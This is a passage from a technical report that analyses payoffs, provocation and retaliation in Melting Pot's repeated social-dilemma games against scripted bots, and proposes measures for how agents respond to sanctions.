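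Learned self-defence may be closer to what an agent would encounter outside a test, but it is harder to study. The word "sometimes" doesn't specify how often the bots retaliate, and they may react to different things, such as a hit from the beam, an approaching player or fresh paint on one of their walls. An evaluator could have a simple scripted player attack the bots in a standard way and count how often they fire back. The two-hit rule also lets an agent remove a bot before it can retaliate, by hitting it twice in quick succession. If the bot wins the fight, the agent is out for the rest of the episode, so the evaluator can't observe how it behaves afterwards.

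## What provoking a bot earns or costs in each game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, an agent that defects against a cooperating bot earns 2 points more from that encounter than it would by cooperating, but then loses reward for as long as the sanction lasts. In Stag Hunt, the defection itself also lowers its reward. Whether provocation increases the agent's total reward depends on the payoffs, the bot's rule and how often the two meet again.

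### From inventories to rewards

Agapiou and colleagues give each game a payoff matrix, *A*. The rows are the player's own moves and the columns are the partner's, with cooperation (dove or stag) first. In the matrices below, a semicolon separates the rows.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix *A* | [3 0; 5 1] | [3 2; 5 0] | [4 0; 2 2] |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 4 |
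| Agent cooperates, bot defects | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects, bot cooperates | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Each player's inventory gives a probability for each move. If *v* lists the agent's two probabilities and *w* the bot's, the agent's reward is

reward = *v*ᵀ*Aw*

This is the average of the four payoffs, weighted by how likely each pair of moves is. Swapping *v* and *w* gives the bot's reward. According to *The Matrix*, the player who fires the beam is the row player, but these games are symmetric, so who fires doesn't affect the rewards.

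Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agent holds one green resource and three red ones, and the bot holds four green and one red. The agent cooperates with probability 0.25 and the bot with probability 0.8. The agent's reward is

3 × 0.25 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.25 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.75 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.75 × 0.2 = 3.75

and the bot's is 1.0. If the agent had brought three green and one red instead, it would have earned 2.85 and the bot 2.60. The red resources therefore earned the agent 0.90 and cost the bot 1.60.

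In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's reward is 3 + 2*p* − 3*q* − *pq*, where *p* is the agent's probability of defecting and *q* is the bot's. An agent that knows its own inventory and reward could use this formula to calculate *q* exactly. In Stag Hunt, an agent that plays pure hare earns 2 whatever the bot does, so it can't infer the bot's behavior from its reward.

### Fifty encounters with a grim reciprocator

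The totals below assume pure moves and 50 encounters, about the fewest that trained agents usually have in a Repeated game. *Real Matrix* documents versions of these games without a map, where anyone could check these totals. In those versions, each player makes one pure choice per step, though the default length is 100 steps rather than 50.

These totals are easy to work out because the bot's rule never changes. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, explains that an agent faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem when the other players' behaviour is fixed, but not when they are also learning. Here the agent only has to plan around the few states in the bot's script.

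| Game | Agent's play against a hair-trigger bot | Agent's total | Bot's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate throughout | 150 | 150 |
| | Defect throughout | 54 | 49 |
| | Defect once, then cooperate | 5 | 245 |
| Chicken | Dove throughout | 150 | 150 |
| | Hawk once, then dove | 103 | 247 |
| | Hawk throughout | 5 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | Stag throughout | 200 | 200 |
| | Hare throughout | 100 | 98 |
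| | Hare once, then stag | 2 | 98 |

Cooperating throughout is the best of these plans in all three games, but the best reply after a provocation depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent should keep defecting, which earns 1 per encounter instead of 0. In Chicken, it should switch to dove, which earns 2 against a hawk. An agent that keeps playing hawk gives up 98 points and lowers the bot's score by 245. In Stag Hunt, the agent should keep playing hare.

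An agent loses less by provoking the bot near the end of an episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gains overall only if it provokes the bot in the last encounter, and it breaks even with two encounters left. In Chicken, it gains with one or two left and breaks even with three. This is hard to exploit because the ending is random. Whenever an episode continues past one of its checks, the agent can expect about 1,000 more steps, or about 50 more encounters.

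Training can make an agent give less weight to later losses. With these Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, as with Slantchev's, an agent gains nothing by defecting against grim trigger if it gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. Against tit-for-tat, the weight must be at least two thirds, because defecting once and then cooperating earns 5 over two rounds, while cooperating in both earns 3 plus 3 times the weight. Agapiou and colleagues trained their agents with a discount of 0.99 per step, so if encounters are 20 steps apart, the next one has a weight of about 0.82, which is enough for cooperation in either case. If they were more than 40 steps apart, the weight would be too low against tit-for-tat.

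A bot with a limit of *k* strikes leaves the agent *k* − 1 defections without a sanction. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, each is worth 2 points, so the best total is

150 + 2(*k* − 1)

or 152 against a two-strikes bot and 154 against a three-strikes bot, leaving aside a lucky defection in the last encounter. The agent has little to gain from knowing the limit and much to lose from guessing it wrongly. If it defects once in the Prisoner's Dilemma in the hope of gaining those 2 points, a hair-trigger bot costs it about 97. The gamble therefore loses on average if more than about 2% of the grim reciprocators it might meet are hair-trigger. In Stag Hunt, the unpunished defections are worthless, since each costs the agent 2 points.

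### Taking turns with tit-for-tat

Because a tit-for-tat bot forgives, the agent can judge a provocation by adding up its payoffs from two encounters. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent earns 5 by defecting and then 0 by cooperating while the bot retaliates. It would have earned 6 by cooperating both times, so the provocation lowers its total from 150 to 149. Each further defection in a row lowers the total by another 2 points, because both players then earn 1 each instead of 3.

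The same two moves in Stag Hunt earn 2 instead of 8. In Chicken, they earn 5 and then 2, a total of 7, while playing dove twice earns 6. No pattern earns the agent more than alternating hawk and dove, which averages 3.5 per encounter, or 175 over 50 encounters. The bot also averages 3.5, because it plays hawk whenever the agent plays dove. Counting each of the agent's hawk moves as a provocation would give 25 provocations in an episode where the bot earned more than it would have if both had always played dove.

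Agapiou and colleagues recommend this alternation, but its advantage can vanish when inventories are mixed. If both players pick up five resources of one colour before each encounter, each still has a 1/7 chance of making the other move. Alternating then earns about 3.01 per encounter, and steady dove about 3.06. With six pick-ups the two earn the same, and with seven, alternation earns only slightly more, 3.10 to 3.06. Collecting more resources also takes time and so allows fewer encounters, which means alternation is probably worth much less in play than in theory.

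Noisy tit-for-tat makes forgiveness more valuable. If the bot defects by mistake in 10% of the encounters in which it should cooperate, an agent that keeps cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma would earn about 135 points. An agent that copies the bot's every move would earn about 92, because it and the bot would fall into alternating defections and eventually into permanent mutual defection.

With a corrigible bot, the agent has to defect to get a good result. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates with this bot earns nothing, and one that always defects earns 50. An agent that defects once and then always cooperates earns 145, if one defection is enough to change the bot and the bot copies that defection once before it cooperates.

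### Defecting just below the cut-off

The agent may have a more profitable option than open defection. On one possible reading of the rules, the scripts count an encounter as a defection only when red resources are in the majority. If so, an agent could bring four green and three red resources to every encounter and never provoke the bot.

Against a Prisoner's Dilemma bot holding six green and one red, this agent would earn about 3.37 points per encounter, compared with 2.84 for an agent with the same inventory as the bot. Over 50 encounters, the extra red resources would earn the agent about 27 points and lower the bot's score by about 45. The one unpunished defection that a two-strikes bot allows adds only 2 points. In Chicken, the same inventory would earn about 3.47 per encounter, more than an agent with five pick-ups would earn by always playing dove or by alternating.

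If the scripts require a clear surplus of red before the bot retaliates, the agent could collect even more red without triggering a sanction. An evaluator who counts only sanctions would wrongly conclude that the agent was fully cooperative.

### Testing an unknown partner

So far the agent has known its partner's rule. In a test it doesn't, and an unconditional cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma would let it earn 250 by defecting throughout, 100 more than by cooperating. Let *c* be the chance that the partner is an unconditional cooperator rather than a hair-trigger bot. Steady defection beats cooperation if

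250*c* + 54(1 − *c*) > 150

so *c* must exceed 96/196, or about 49%. Watching the bot's response would not improve on this. After the first defection, the agent does best to keep defecting against either partner, so it gains nothing by finding out which one it has.

The information becomes useful once the bot might also be playing tit-for-tat. An agent could test its partner by defecting once, then cooperating in the next encounter and seeing what the bot does. If the bot cooperates, the agent defects from then on. If the bot retaliates, the agent cooperates once more. It then keeps cooperating if the bot has forgiven it and defects for good if not. The table compares this plan with two simpler ones.

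| Partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect throughout | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 150 | 250 | 248 |
| Hair-trigger grim reciprocator | 150 | 54 | 52 |
| Two-strikes grim reciprocator | 150 | 58 | 60 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 54 | 149 |

Testing a partner by defecting gains the agent 98 points against an unconditional cooperator, loses it 98 against a hair-trigger bot and loses it 1 against tit-for-tat. Without two-strikes bots, the test therefore raises the agent's expected score roughly when unconditional cooperators outnumber hair-trigger bots, however many tit-for-tat players there are. This rule fails when two-strikes bots are present, because they don't retaliate after the first defection and the agent mistakes them for unconditional cooperators.

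Testing a partner by provoking it earns nearly as much as cooperating in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios listed by Agapiou and colleagues, who advise against such tests. This comparison assumes that an agent is equally likely to face each of the ten scenarios, and it counts only partners that open with cooperation. One of these bots switches to defection unprovoked. If it switches halfway through, the test earns about 1 point more per episode than cooperating and responding to the switch. If it switches after ten encounters, the test earns about 4 points less. These figures also assume that the noisy tit-for-tat bot makes no errors. An error at the wrong moment could make it look like a grim reciprocator, so cooperating probably earns slightly more, and it is certainly less risky.

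Testing is more attractive in Chicken, because an agent that has provoked a hair-trigger bot can still earn 2 per encounter by playing dove. A test loses about 47 points against that bot but gains about 25 against tit-for-tat, by starting the alternation, and about 98 against an unconditional dove. If the three bots were equally common, testing would gain about 25 points on average. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, testing against the same mix would lose a third of a point on average. These figures again assume pure moves; if moves aren't pure, the gain from alternating largely disappears. In Stag Hunt, an agent has no reason to test a cooperating partner, since stag is the best reply whichever bot it is.

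Carmel and Markovitch (1998) built this reasoning into an agent that assigns probabilities to several models of its opponent. It judges each action by its expected long-run reward and by what it would reveal about the opponent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this method of exploring did better than the alternatives they tried. Considering what an action would reveal is essential here because unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim reciprocators all behave alike until someone defects. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Bayesian player that assigns probabilities to these three types and to a constant defector. If such a player always cooperated, it could rule out the defector but would never learn which of the other three it had met.

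An agent also has to draw the right conclusion from its test. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* includes a strategy called Prober, which defects on its second move. For the rest of the match, it plays tit-for-tat if the other player keeps cooperating and defects if the other player retaliates. With Melting Pot's payoffs, Prober would earn only about 152 from an unconditional cooperator it could have exploited, and less than 60 from a tit-for-tat player that was ready to forgive. Prober treats retaliation as a sign of hostility, but in this game it often means that cooperating would earn more.

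The way an agent measures regret, the points it missed by not playing differently, can push it towards defection. An agent that has cooperated 50 times with a hair-trigger bot could calculate that defecting against the same 50 cooperative moves would have earned it 100 points more, even though the bot would have stopped cooperating once provoked. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, show that players who minimise this kind of regret end up in mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They propose a measure that accounts for how opponents would have responded, and two tit-for-tat players do well under it.

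Even this measure cannot make learning safe against every partner. Liu and colleagues show that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds unless there are limits on how much the players' strategies depend on the distant past. For example, an agent that defects once early on against a hair-trigger bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma loses 2 points in every later encounter, and nothing it learns will recover them. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves that no learning algorithm can rule out lasting regret against sufficiently open-ended partners, even in a game where the players only have to make matching choices. An agent therefore has to rely on some assumption about which partners are common.

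### Fewer meetings in the Arena games

If an encounter in an Arena game takes about 100 steps, including the time off the map, an average episode has time for 20 encounters, or just under three with each of the seven bots.

Suppose first that each bot retaliates only for what the agent did to it. Over *m* meetings with one hair-trigger bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, steady defection earns *m* + 4 and cooperation earns 3*m*. Defection earns more if they meet once (5 to 3), the two tie at 6 if they meet twice, and cooperation earns more if they meet three times (9 to 7). Over three meetings with each of seven bots, a cooperator would earn 63 and a defector 49. The defector earns 22% less than the cooperator, compared with 64% less over 50 encounters with a single bot. Fresh partners also make testing more attractive, because with three meetings per bot, steady defection beats cooperation if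 the chance of an unconditional cooperator exceeds 25%, compared with 49% for 50 encounters with one bot.

However, retaliation spreads among the Arena bots, which restores much of the deterrent. If all eight players form random pairs in each round, an agent that always defects will meet fewer than three bots that are still cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it would earn about 31 points in 20 encounters, while a steady cooperator would earn 60. In Chicken, an agent that could tell which bots were still playing dove might play hawk against them and dove against the rest. It would earn about 49, so it would lose much less than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The bots would lose more, since two hawks earn nothing when they meet.

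An agent may not have learned to give these losses their full weight. If it meets a particular bot every 700 steps on average, a discount factor of 0.99 per step reduces the value of rewards from their next meeting to less than a thousandth. The agent then has almost no incentive to consider whether that bot will remember a defection, though it might still respond to a wave of retaliation that reaches it sooner.

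Agapiou and colleagues advise playing hawk *k* times against each of Chicken's mixed grim reciprocators, which is odd because the *k*-th hawk triggers retaliation. The small number of meetings also affects whether this is good advice. If retaliation did not spread, playing hawk *k* times and then dove would earn 2*m* + 3*k* over *m* meetings, while stopping at *k* − 1 hawks would earn 3*m* + 2(*k* − 1). The extra hawk would earn more if *m* were less than *k* + 2.

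With three meetings, the two plans tie at 9 points against a hair-trigger bot. The plan with the extra hawk wins 12 to 11 against a two-strikes bot and 15 to 13 against a three-strikes bot. The advice to play the extra hawk could therefore be right when there are few meetings, but then playing hawk only once against each two-strikes bot would be too cautious. The two pieces of advice can't both be right for the same number of meetings. Because retaliation spreads, *k* − 1 hawks is the safer limit, and even that limit requires the agent to know each bot's *k*.

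### The two free coins

Agapiou and colleagues also state that an agent maximises its score against all four reciprocating bots in Coins by taking only coins of its own colour. This can't be quite right for the two generous bots, because they tolerate two mismatched coins in any 150 steps, and each of those coins is worth 1 point to the agent.

Suppose that equal numbers of coins of each colour appear and that two players who want the same coin are equally likely to get it. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point for every coin of its own colour that appears. If both defect, each takes half of all the coins but loses 2 points for every coin of its own colour that the other takes, so its reward averages zero. Agapiou and colleagues also report scores around zero when both players defect.

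At the regrowth rate in meltingpot-pz's example settings, at most about 11 coins of the agent's colour would appear in 150 steps. Two unpunished mismatched coins would therefore raise a cooperator's points over those steps by at least 18%, provided it could pick them up without a detour. Taking two in every 150-step window would earn the agent about 30 extra points over an average episode of about 2,300 steps, and the bot would lose about 60. A third mismatched coin within the window would earn 1 more point but set off 150 steps of punishment, in which the agent could lose about 11 points.

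The official advice is sound for the harsh bots. Taking a single mismatched coin earns the agent 1 point, but the bot then defects for 100 steps, and the agent would lose about 7 points if it defected too. Against the harsh strong reciprocator, the agent has to hold back while the bot takes its coins, so it could lose up to about 16 points.

An agent that doesn't know which bot it faces can take one mismatched coin and see how the bot responds. If the bot must be either the plain generous one or the plain harsh one, the agent risks about 6 points for a chance of gaining 30, so the test raises its expected score if the chance of a generous bot is above roughly one in six. If the harsh bot is the strong kind, that chance has to be above about one in three. A failed test loses far fewer points here than with a hair-trigger bot in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the punishment ends and the agent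 can go back to cooperating.

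## Telling avoidance, escalation and indifference apart

In Coins, the log entry is the same whether an agent takes a mismatched coin to test its partner or walks onto one by accident. An evaluator can tell the two apart only from the rest of the episode: how often the agent defects before any sanction, how its behavior changes after one, and whether it tries to restore cooperation.

An agent shows avoidance if it seldom defects while the bot is still cooperating, despite many chances to. It shows escalation if it harms the bot more after a sanction than before, beyond what its own reward would justify. It shows indifference if it plays as it would have without the sanction. One agent can show more than one of these. For example, it might avoid provoking a bot for 30 encounters, then provoke it by accident and escalate. If an agent never provokes the bot, its log contains no evidence of how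 it would respond to a sanction.

### What to count

Research on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma already has measures for some of this. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) defines a player's "troublemaking" as how often it defects unprovoked, measured as the share of rounds following a cooperative move by the opponent in which the player defects. Low troublemaking is close to avoidance.

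Their "retaliatory" measure is less useful here because it covers only reactions to "uncalled" defections, meaning those that open the game or follow a cooperative move. A tit-for-tat bot's sanction follows the agent's own defection, so the agent's reaction to it doesn't count. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) defines retaliation more loosely, as any defection straight after the opponent's defection. That would include reactions to a sanction, but it would mix them with reactions to an unprovoked attack. Neither measure was designed for an agent that provoked its partner, so the table adds measures designed for that case.

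| Measure | How to count it | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Provocation rate | Share of encounters before the first sanction in which the agent defects | Adapted from Fontana and colleagues |
| Persistence | Share of encounters in which the agent defects after it has seen a sanction and while the sanction lasts | Derived here |
| Costly harm | Points the bot loses through defections that also lower the agent's own total for the episode | Derived here |
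| Repair delay | Encounters from the first sanction to the agent's next cooperative move | Derived here |
| Lasting repair | Share of sanctions after which both players cooperate for five encounters in a row | Derived here |

Persistence is measured from the encounter after the first sanctioned one. The agent commits to its inventory before it learns the result of the first sanctioned encounter, so its move in that encounter usually can't be a response to the sanction. It can be if the agent saw the bot collect red beforehand.

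Costly harm is the relevant measure of escalation. The bot's rule is fixed, so an evaluator knows the best reply at each point and can calculate costly harm from it. This measure misses harm outside encounters, such as shooting green resources. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "niceness network" trained to estimate how much each action by one agent raises or lowers another agent's future reward. A similar network could score every step of an episode, including those outside encounters, though its estimates would be less reliable for actions that were rare in its training data.

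### Four probabilities and two invented logs

A more detailed description of an agent's conduct uses the chance that it cooperates after each possible outcome of the previous encounter. Nowak and Sigmund used probabilistic strategies in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), and Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, write any strategy that remembers one round as four such probabilities:

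(*p*CC, *p*CD, *p*DC, *p*DD)

The first letter is the player's own last move and the second is its partner's. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0, 1, 0), because it copies the partner's last move. Baek, Jeong and colleagues write grim trigger as (1, 0, 0, 0) in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016). Win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one, is (1, 0, 0, 1).

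For a focal agent, 1 − *p*CC is the chance that it defects after both players have cooperated. *p*DC is the chance that it goes back to cooperating after a defection the bot has not yet retaliated against. *p*CD is the chance that it keeps cooperating after the bot has defected against it, and *p*DD is the chance that it cooperates after both have defected.

In the invented logs below, each agent plays 12 encounters of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a tit-for-tat bot. C is cooperation and D is defection.

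| Encounter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C |
| A's bot | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |
| Agent B | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | C | C |
| B's bot | C | C | C | C | C | D | D | D | D | C | C | C |

Both agents defect four times, so a simple count can't separate them. The four probabilities do.

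| Outcome of the last encounter | A then cooperates | B then cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated (CC) | 0 of 4 times | 5 of 6 times |
| Only the bot defected (CD) | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Only the agent defected (DC) | 4 of 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Both defected (DD) | – | 1 of 3 |

Agent A provokes the bot four times and B only once, but B takes longer to cooperate after a sanction. It sees the sanction in encounter 6, defects in encounters 7 and 8, and cooperates in encounter 9, so its persistence is two in three.

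A may be indifferent to the bot, even though it appears to keep offending and promptly make amends. Its moves repeat every three encounters, and an agent that followed this cycle without paying any attention to the bot would have left exactly the same log.

A published index does not settle the matter. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) defines the degree of reciprocity as the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated, minus the probability of cooperating after the partner defected. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for any player that ignores its partner, but the estimate from A's log is 4/8 − 3/3, or −0.5, even if A ignores the bot. Because the bot copies A, A's own cycle of moves looks like a response to the bot. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) uses a related measure, the correlation between the punishment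 a player receives in one round and the punishment it deals in the next. Any such index can mislead when the partner's moves depend on the agent's.

The probabilities also need enough data. Against a hair-trigger bot, an agent has exactly one chance to show *p*DC, because the bot defects from then on. Against an unconditional cooperator, the agent never reaches CD or DD. Only the tit-for-tat bots let an evaluator estimate all four probabilities, and even then an agent that rarely defects will produce few cases. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) addresses this by reporting how often each outcome occurred alongside the same four rates, a practice worth copying.

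### What each game can reveal

The same move can mean different things in different games. The table covers pure moves against a grim reciprocator that has already switched to defection (hawk or hare).

| | Agent earns by defecting | Agent earns by cooperating | Bot loses if the agent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Stag Hunt | 2 | 0 | 0 |

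In the Prisoner's Dilemma, once the bot starts defecting, the agent's best reply is to keep defecting. This hurts the bot, but an agent that cared only about its own reward would do the same, so it isn't evidence of escalation. Going back to cooperating is more surprising. The agent may be trying to restore cooperation, which isn't possible with this bot, or it may not have noticed that the bot's behavior changed.

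Chicken is the most informative of the three games. Once the bot has switched to hawk, an agent that keeps playing hawk gives up 2 points per encounter and deprives the bot of 5, which is what costly harm is meant to measure. But dove is the better reply only if the bot is more than 50% likely to play hawk, and the agent can't see the bot's inventory, so it needs a fair chance to recognise the switch. Playing hawk once or twice after the sanction is therefore weak evidence, while doing so 30 times in a row is hard to explain by uncertainty. An agent that switches to dove may only be taking the 2 points, so the switch doesn't prove that it wants to make peace.

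In Stag Hunt, an agent can't escalate through encounters, because a bot that plays pure hare earns 2 whatever the agent does. Hare is also hard to interpret before the sanction. It could be spite, since it lowers a stag-playing bot's payoff by 4 points and the agent's own by 2, or caution, since hare is the safer choice for an agent that thinks its partner will probably play hare. Such caution should fade as the partner keeps playing stag. If an agent still plays hare after 20 encounters with a bot that has always played stag, caution is no longer a good explanation, but failure to learn the game still is.

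Repair is possible only with a bot that can forgive. An evaluator could measure both repair delay and lasting repair with the tit-for-tat bots and with the reciprocating bots in Coins, where they would count steps instead of encounters. A grim bot never forgives, so the evaluator could use repair delay only to record attempts at repair.

### The same agent with two different bots

An evaluator can check whether a sanction changed an agent's behavior by testing the agent with both an unconditional cooperator and a retaliating bot. If the agent behaves the same way with both, the sanction had no effect. For example, if Agent A defected in encounters 2, 5, 8 and 11 with a bot that never retaliated, its apparent repairs would be part of a fixed cycle.

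This matched comparison was worked out for this report, but parts of it have precedents. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests every model against the same fixed strategies, including an unconditional cooperator, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) measures troublemaking only against an opponent that always cooperates, and retaliation only against one that moves at random. A random opponent's defections aren't responses to anything, so they avoid the copying problem, but they also can't be sanctions.

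Melting Pot contains suitable pairs, but some work better than others. The comparison is informative only where the best reply to the cooperator differs from the best reply after a sanction.

| Game | Unconditional cooperator | Retaliating bot | Best reply to the cooperator | Best reply after a sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Repeated | Scenario 1 | Scenario 3, hair-trigger | Defect | Defect |
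| Prisoner's Dilemma: Repeated | Scenario 1 | Scenario 5, tit-for-tat | Defect | Cooperate |
| Chicken: Repeated | Scenario 1 | Scenario 3, hair-trigger | Hawk | Dove |
| Stag Hunt: Repeated | Scenario 1 | Scenario 3, hair-trigger | Stag | Hare |
| Coins | Scenario 5 | Scenario 4, harsh strong reciprocator | Ignore colour | Take only its own colour |

In the first pair, identical conduct with both bots does not show whether the agent noticed the sanction. An agent that noticed it and worked out the best reply would defect steadily with both bots, just like an agent that noticed nothing. In the other pairs, identical conduct means the agent is losing reward by failing to adjust.

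An evaluator should line up the two sets of episodes at the agent's first defection, which may come at different times. Both bots follow the same strategy before that point, so the agent should behave the same with each on average. If it doesn't, it may be responding to some other difference between the bots, such as how they move, and the later comparison is suspect.

A difference in how an agent treats the two bots could also be due to chance. Suppose that, in the encounter just after it could have seen a sanction, an agent defects 60% of the time with the cooperator and 40% of the time with the retaliating bot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need nearly 100 episodes with each bot. Using more encounters per episode helps, but encounters in the same episode aren't independent, so 50 of them provide far less information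 than 50 separate episodes.

Comparing each agent separately is also important. Agapiou and colleagues trained five agents in each run on Coins and on these Repeated games. If one of the five escalates and another makes peace, their average could look like indifference.

If an agent never defects and so never receives a sanction, an evaluator can create the situation artificially. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the environment forces one player to defect in round 6 and make a conciliatory move in round 7, and the researchers watch how the other player responds. *From Apology to Action* (2026) presents language-model agents with each outcome of a Prisoner's Dilemma round, then records whether they apologise and what they do next. In Melting Pot, a script could take over the agent for one encounter, collect red, fire the beam and hand back control, with the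 agent's memory running throughout. The agent might never have produced this history itself, so the evaluator should repeat the takeover with the unconditional cooperator and compare the results.

### Restraint from training and adjustment during the episode

An agent that cooperates from the first encounter must have learned to do so in training, because it has never met the bot before. Evidence that an agent adjusts during the episode has to come from how its behavior changes after the sanction, compared with the unconditional cooperator's.

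Agapiou and colleagues saved copies of their agents at regular points in training and tested each copy in every scenario. The same copies could show how the two kinds of restraint develop. If defection falls equally with both bots during training, the agents are becoming more cooperative in general. If it falls only after sanctions, they are learning to respond to retaliation.

An evaluator could also erase the agent's memory, by resetting its LSTM state, just after it has adjusted to a sanction. If the agent was relying on its memory of the sanction, it should go back to playing as it did at the start of the episode, but if its restraint comes from its weights, it should stay restrained. Erasing the memory also removes anything else the agent had learned about the map, so the test needs a control in which the evaluator does the same to an agent that has not been sanctioned. For a language-model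 agent, the equivalent is to delete the sanctioned rounds from the history in its prompt.

### Other explanations for the same log

**Accidental defections.** An agent that tries to collect green may pick up red on the way. If such slips turn 2% of its encounters into defections, it has a 64% chance of provoking a hair-trigger bot at least once in 50 encounters, even though it never means to. Baek and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error. If a player intends to cooperate with probability *p* but makes the wrong move with probability *ε*, an observer sees it cooperate with probability

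*p*′ = (1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*(1 − *p*)

With an error rate of 5%, an agent that cooperates 86% of the time after mutual cooperation intends to do so about 90% of the time. This estimate assumes that errors in both directions are equally likely, which may not be true on a map. Recording whether the agent walked past green to reach red would give better evidence of its intent.

In the Arena games, seven cooperating bots can use up the green resources, leaving mostly red. When the bots retaliate, they collect red instead, so red becomes scarce and green plentiful. An agent that picks up whatever is nearest would therefore seem to provoke the bots at first and make peace after they retaliate, even though it isn't responding to their moves. To detect this, evaluators can compare what the agent picked up with what was within its reach.

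In an Arena game, a bot may sanction the agent after another player defects. An evaluator should separate these sanctions from those the agent provoked and compare the agent's reactions to each. If the agent reacts the same way to both, it is probably responding to the loss of reward and not to any link with its own conduct.

The errors of a noisy tit-for-tat bot are easy to find in the log because they are defections that follow a cooperative move by the agent. The evaluator should exclude them when measuring persistence, but they can help with the copying problem. If the errors are random, they don't depend on the agent's earlier moves, so the evaluator can check whether the agent responds to the bot by comparing the agent's next move after an error with its next move after the bot cooperated. At an assumed error rate of 10%, an episode of 50 encounters would contain up to about five such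 errors.

Corrigible bots reward an agent for punishing them, so an agent's early defections in those scenarios shouldn't count as escalation. The possibility of a corrigible partner also gives an agent in Chicken a reason to answer hawk with hawk briefly. That reason is poor if the bot began by playing dove, since no corrigible bot does that, but the agent may not have learned this. An agent trying to correct its partner should give up when the attempt fails, so this reason doesn't justify playing hawk until the episode ends.

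### Concern for the partner or fear of punishment

An agent that never provokes a grim reciprocator may be trying to avoid harming the bot, or only to avoid harm to itself. Its behavior with that bot can't show which, because provoking the bot leads to both harms.

In scenarios with unconditional cooperators, how an agent behaves after an unpunished defection is more informative than whether it defects at all. These partners never retaliate, but the agent doesn't know that, so if it holds back for the whole episode, it may still be guarding against retaliation. An agent that was only afraid should become bolder as it finds that its defections go unpunished. Win-stay, lose-shift does this, and Nowak and Sigmund count its exploitation of unconditional cooperators among its advantages over tit-for-tat.

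If an agent goes back to cooperating after several unpunished defections, fear of punishment is a less likely explanation. The agent may still not be showing concern for its partner, because tit-for-tat would also go back to cooperating if its partner had cooperated. An agent might have learned the same habit from partners that retaliated in training.

Eccles and colleagues provide evidence that restraint can depend on deterrence. They trained selfish agents alongside partners that received extra reward for matching the selfish agents' level of cooperation. The selfish agents learned to cooperate, but went back to free-riding when training continued without the reciprocating partners. Because this change took further training, a copy of the selfish agents frozen just before those partners left would probably have kept cooperating for a while with harmless ones. A test in Melting Pot uses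 frozen agents, so an agent that shows restraint towards an unconditional cooperator may still have learned that restraint through deterrence.

A sharper test would vary the harm to the partner while keeping the agent's gain from defecting the same. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken allow this, because defecting against a cooperator earns the agent 2 extra points in both games, but the partner loses 3 points in the first and only 1 in the second. An agent that gave weight to its partner's losses should therefore defect less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. So should an agent that feared a grim reciprocator, because it would lose more from permanent retaliation there. The test would separate these two motives only if the agent knew that its partner never retaliates.

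This comparison is difficult for agents that learn from pixels, because developers train them separately on each game, and a difference between the games could come from how training happened to go. A language model can play both games from their payoff tables, and the evaluator can tell it in advance that its partner will always cooperate. If the model still defected less in the Prisoner's Dilemma, fear of punishment would be a poor explanation. The model might only be repeating what people usually write about a famous game, but presenting the same payoffs under unfamiliar names would help to rule that out.

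## How reinforcement-learning agents scored against retaliating bots

The measures in the previous section need a record of every encounter, but Melting Pot's published baselines are totals for whole episodes. A reader therefore has to infer from an agent's reward whether it provoked the bots. This is partly possible from raw returns, and much less so from the scaled scores in the summary charts.

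### How a return becomes a score

Rewards differ greatly between games, so both releases of Melting Pot convert an agent's average return in a scenario into a performance score:

score = (agent's return − lowest return) ÷ (highest return − lowest return)

The lowest and highest returns are those of the worst and best agents in that scenario. The worst is usually an agent that picks its actions at random. The best is usually an "exploiter", a selfish agent trained for up to a billion steps in the test scenario itself. This training deliberately breaks the zero-shot rule in order to estimate how much reward the scenario offers.

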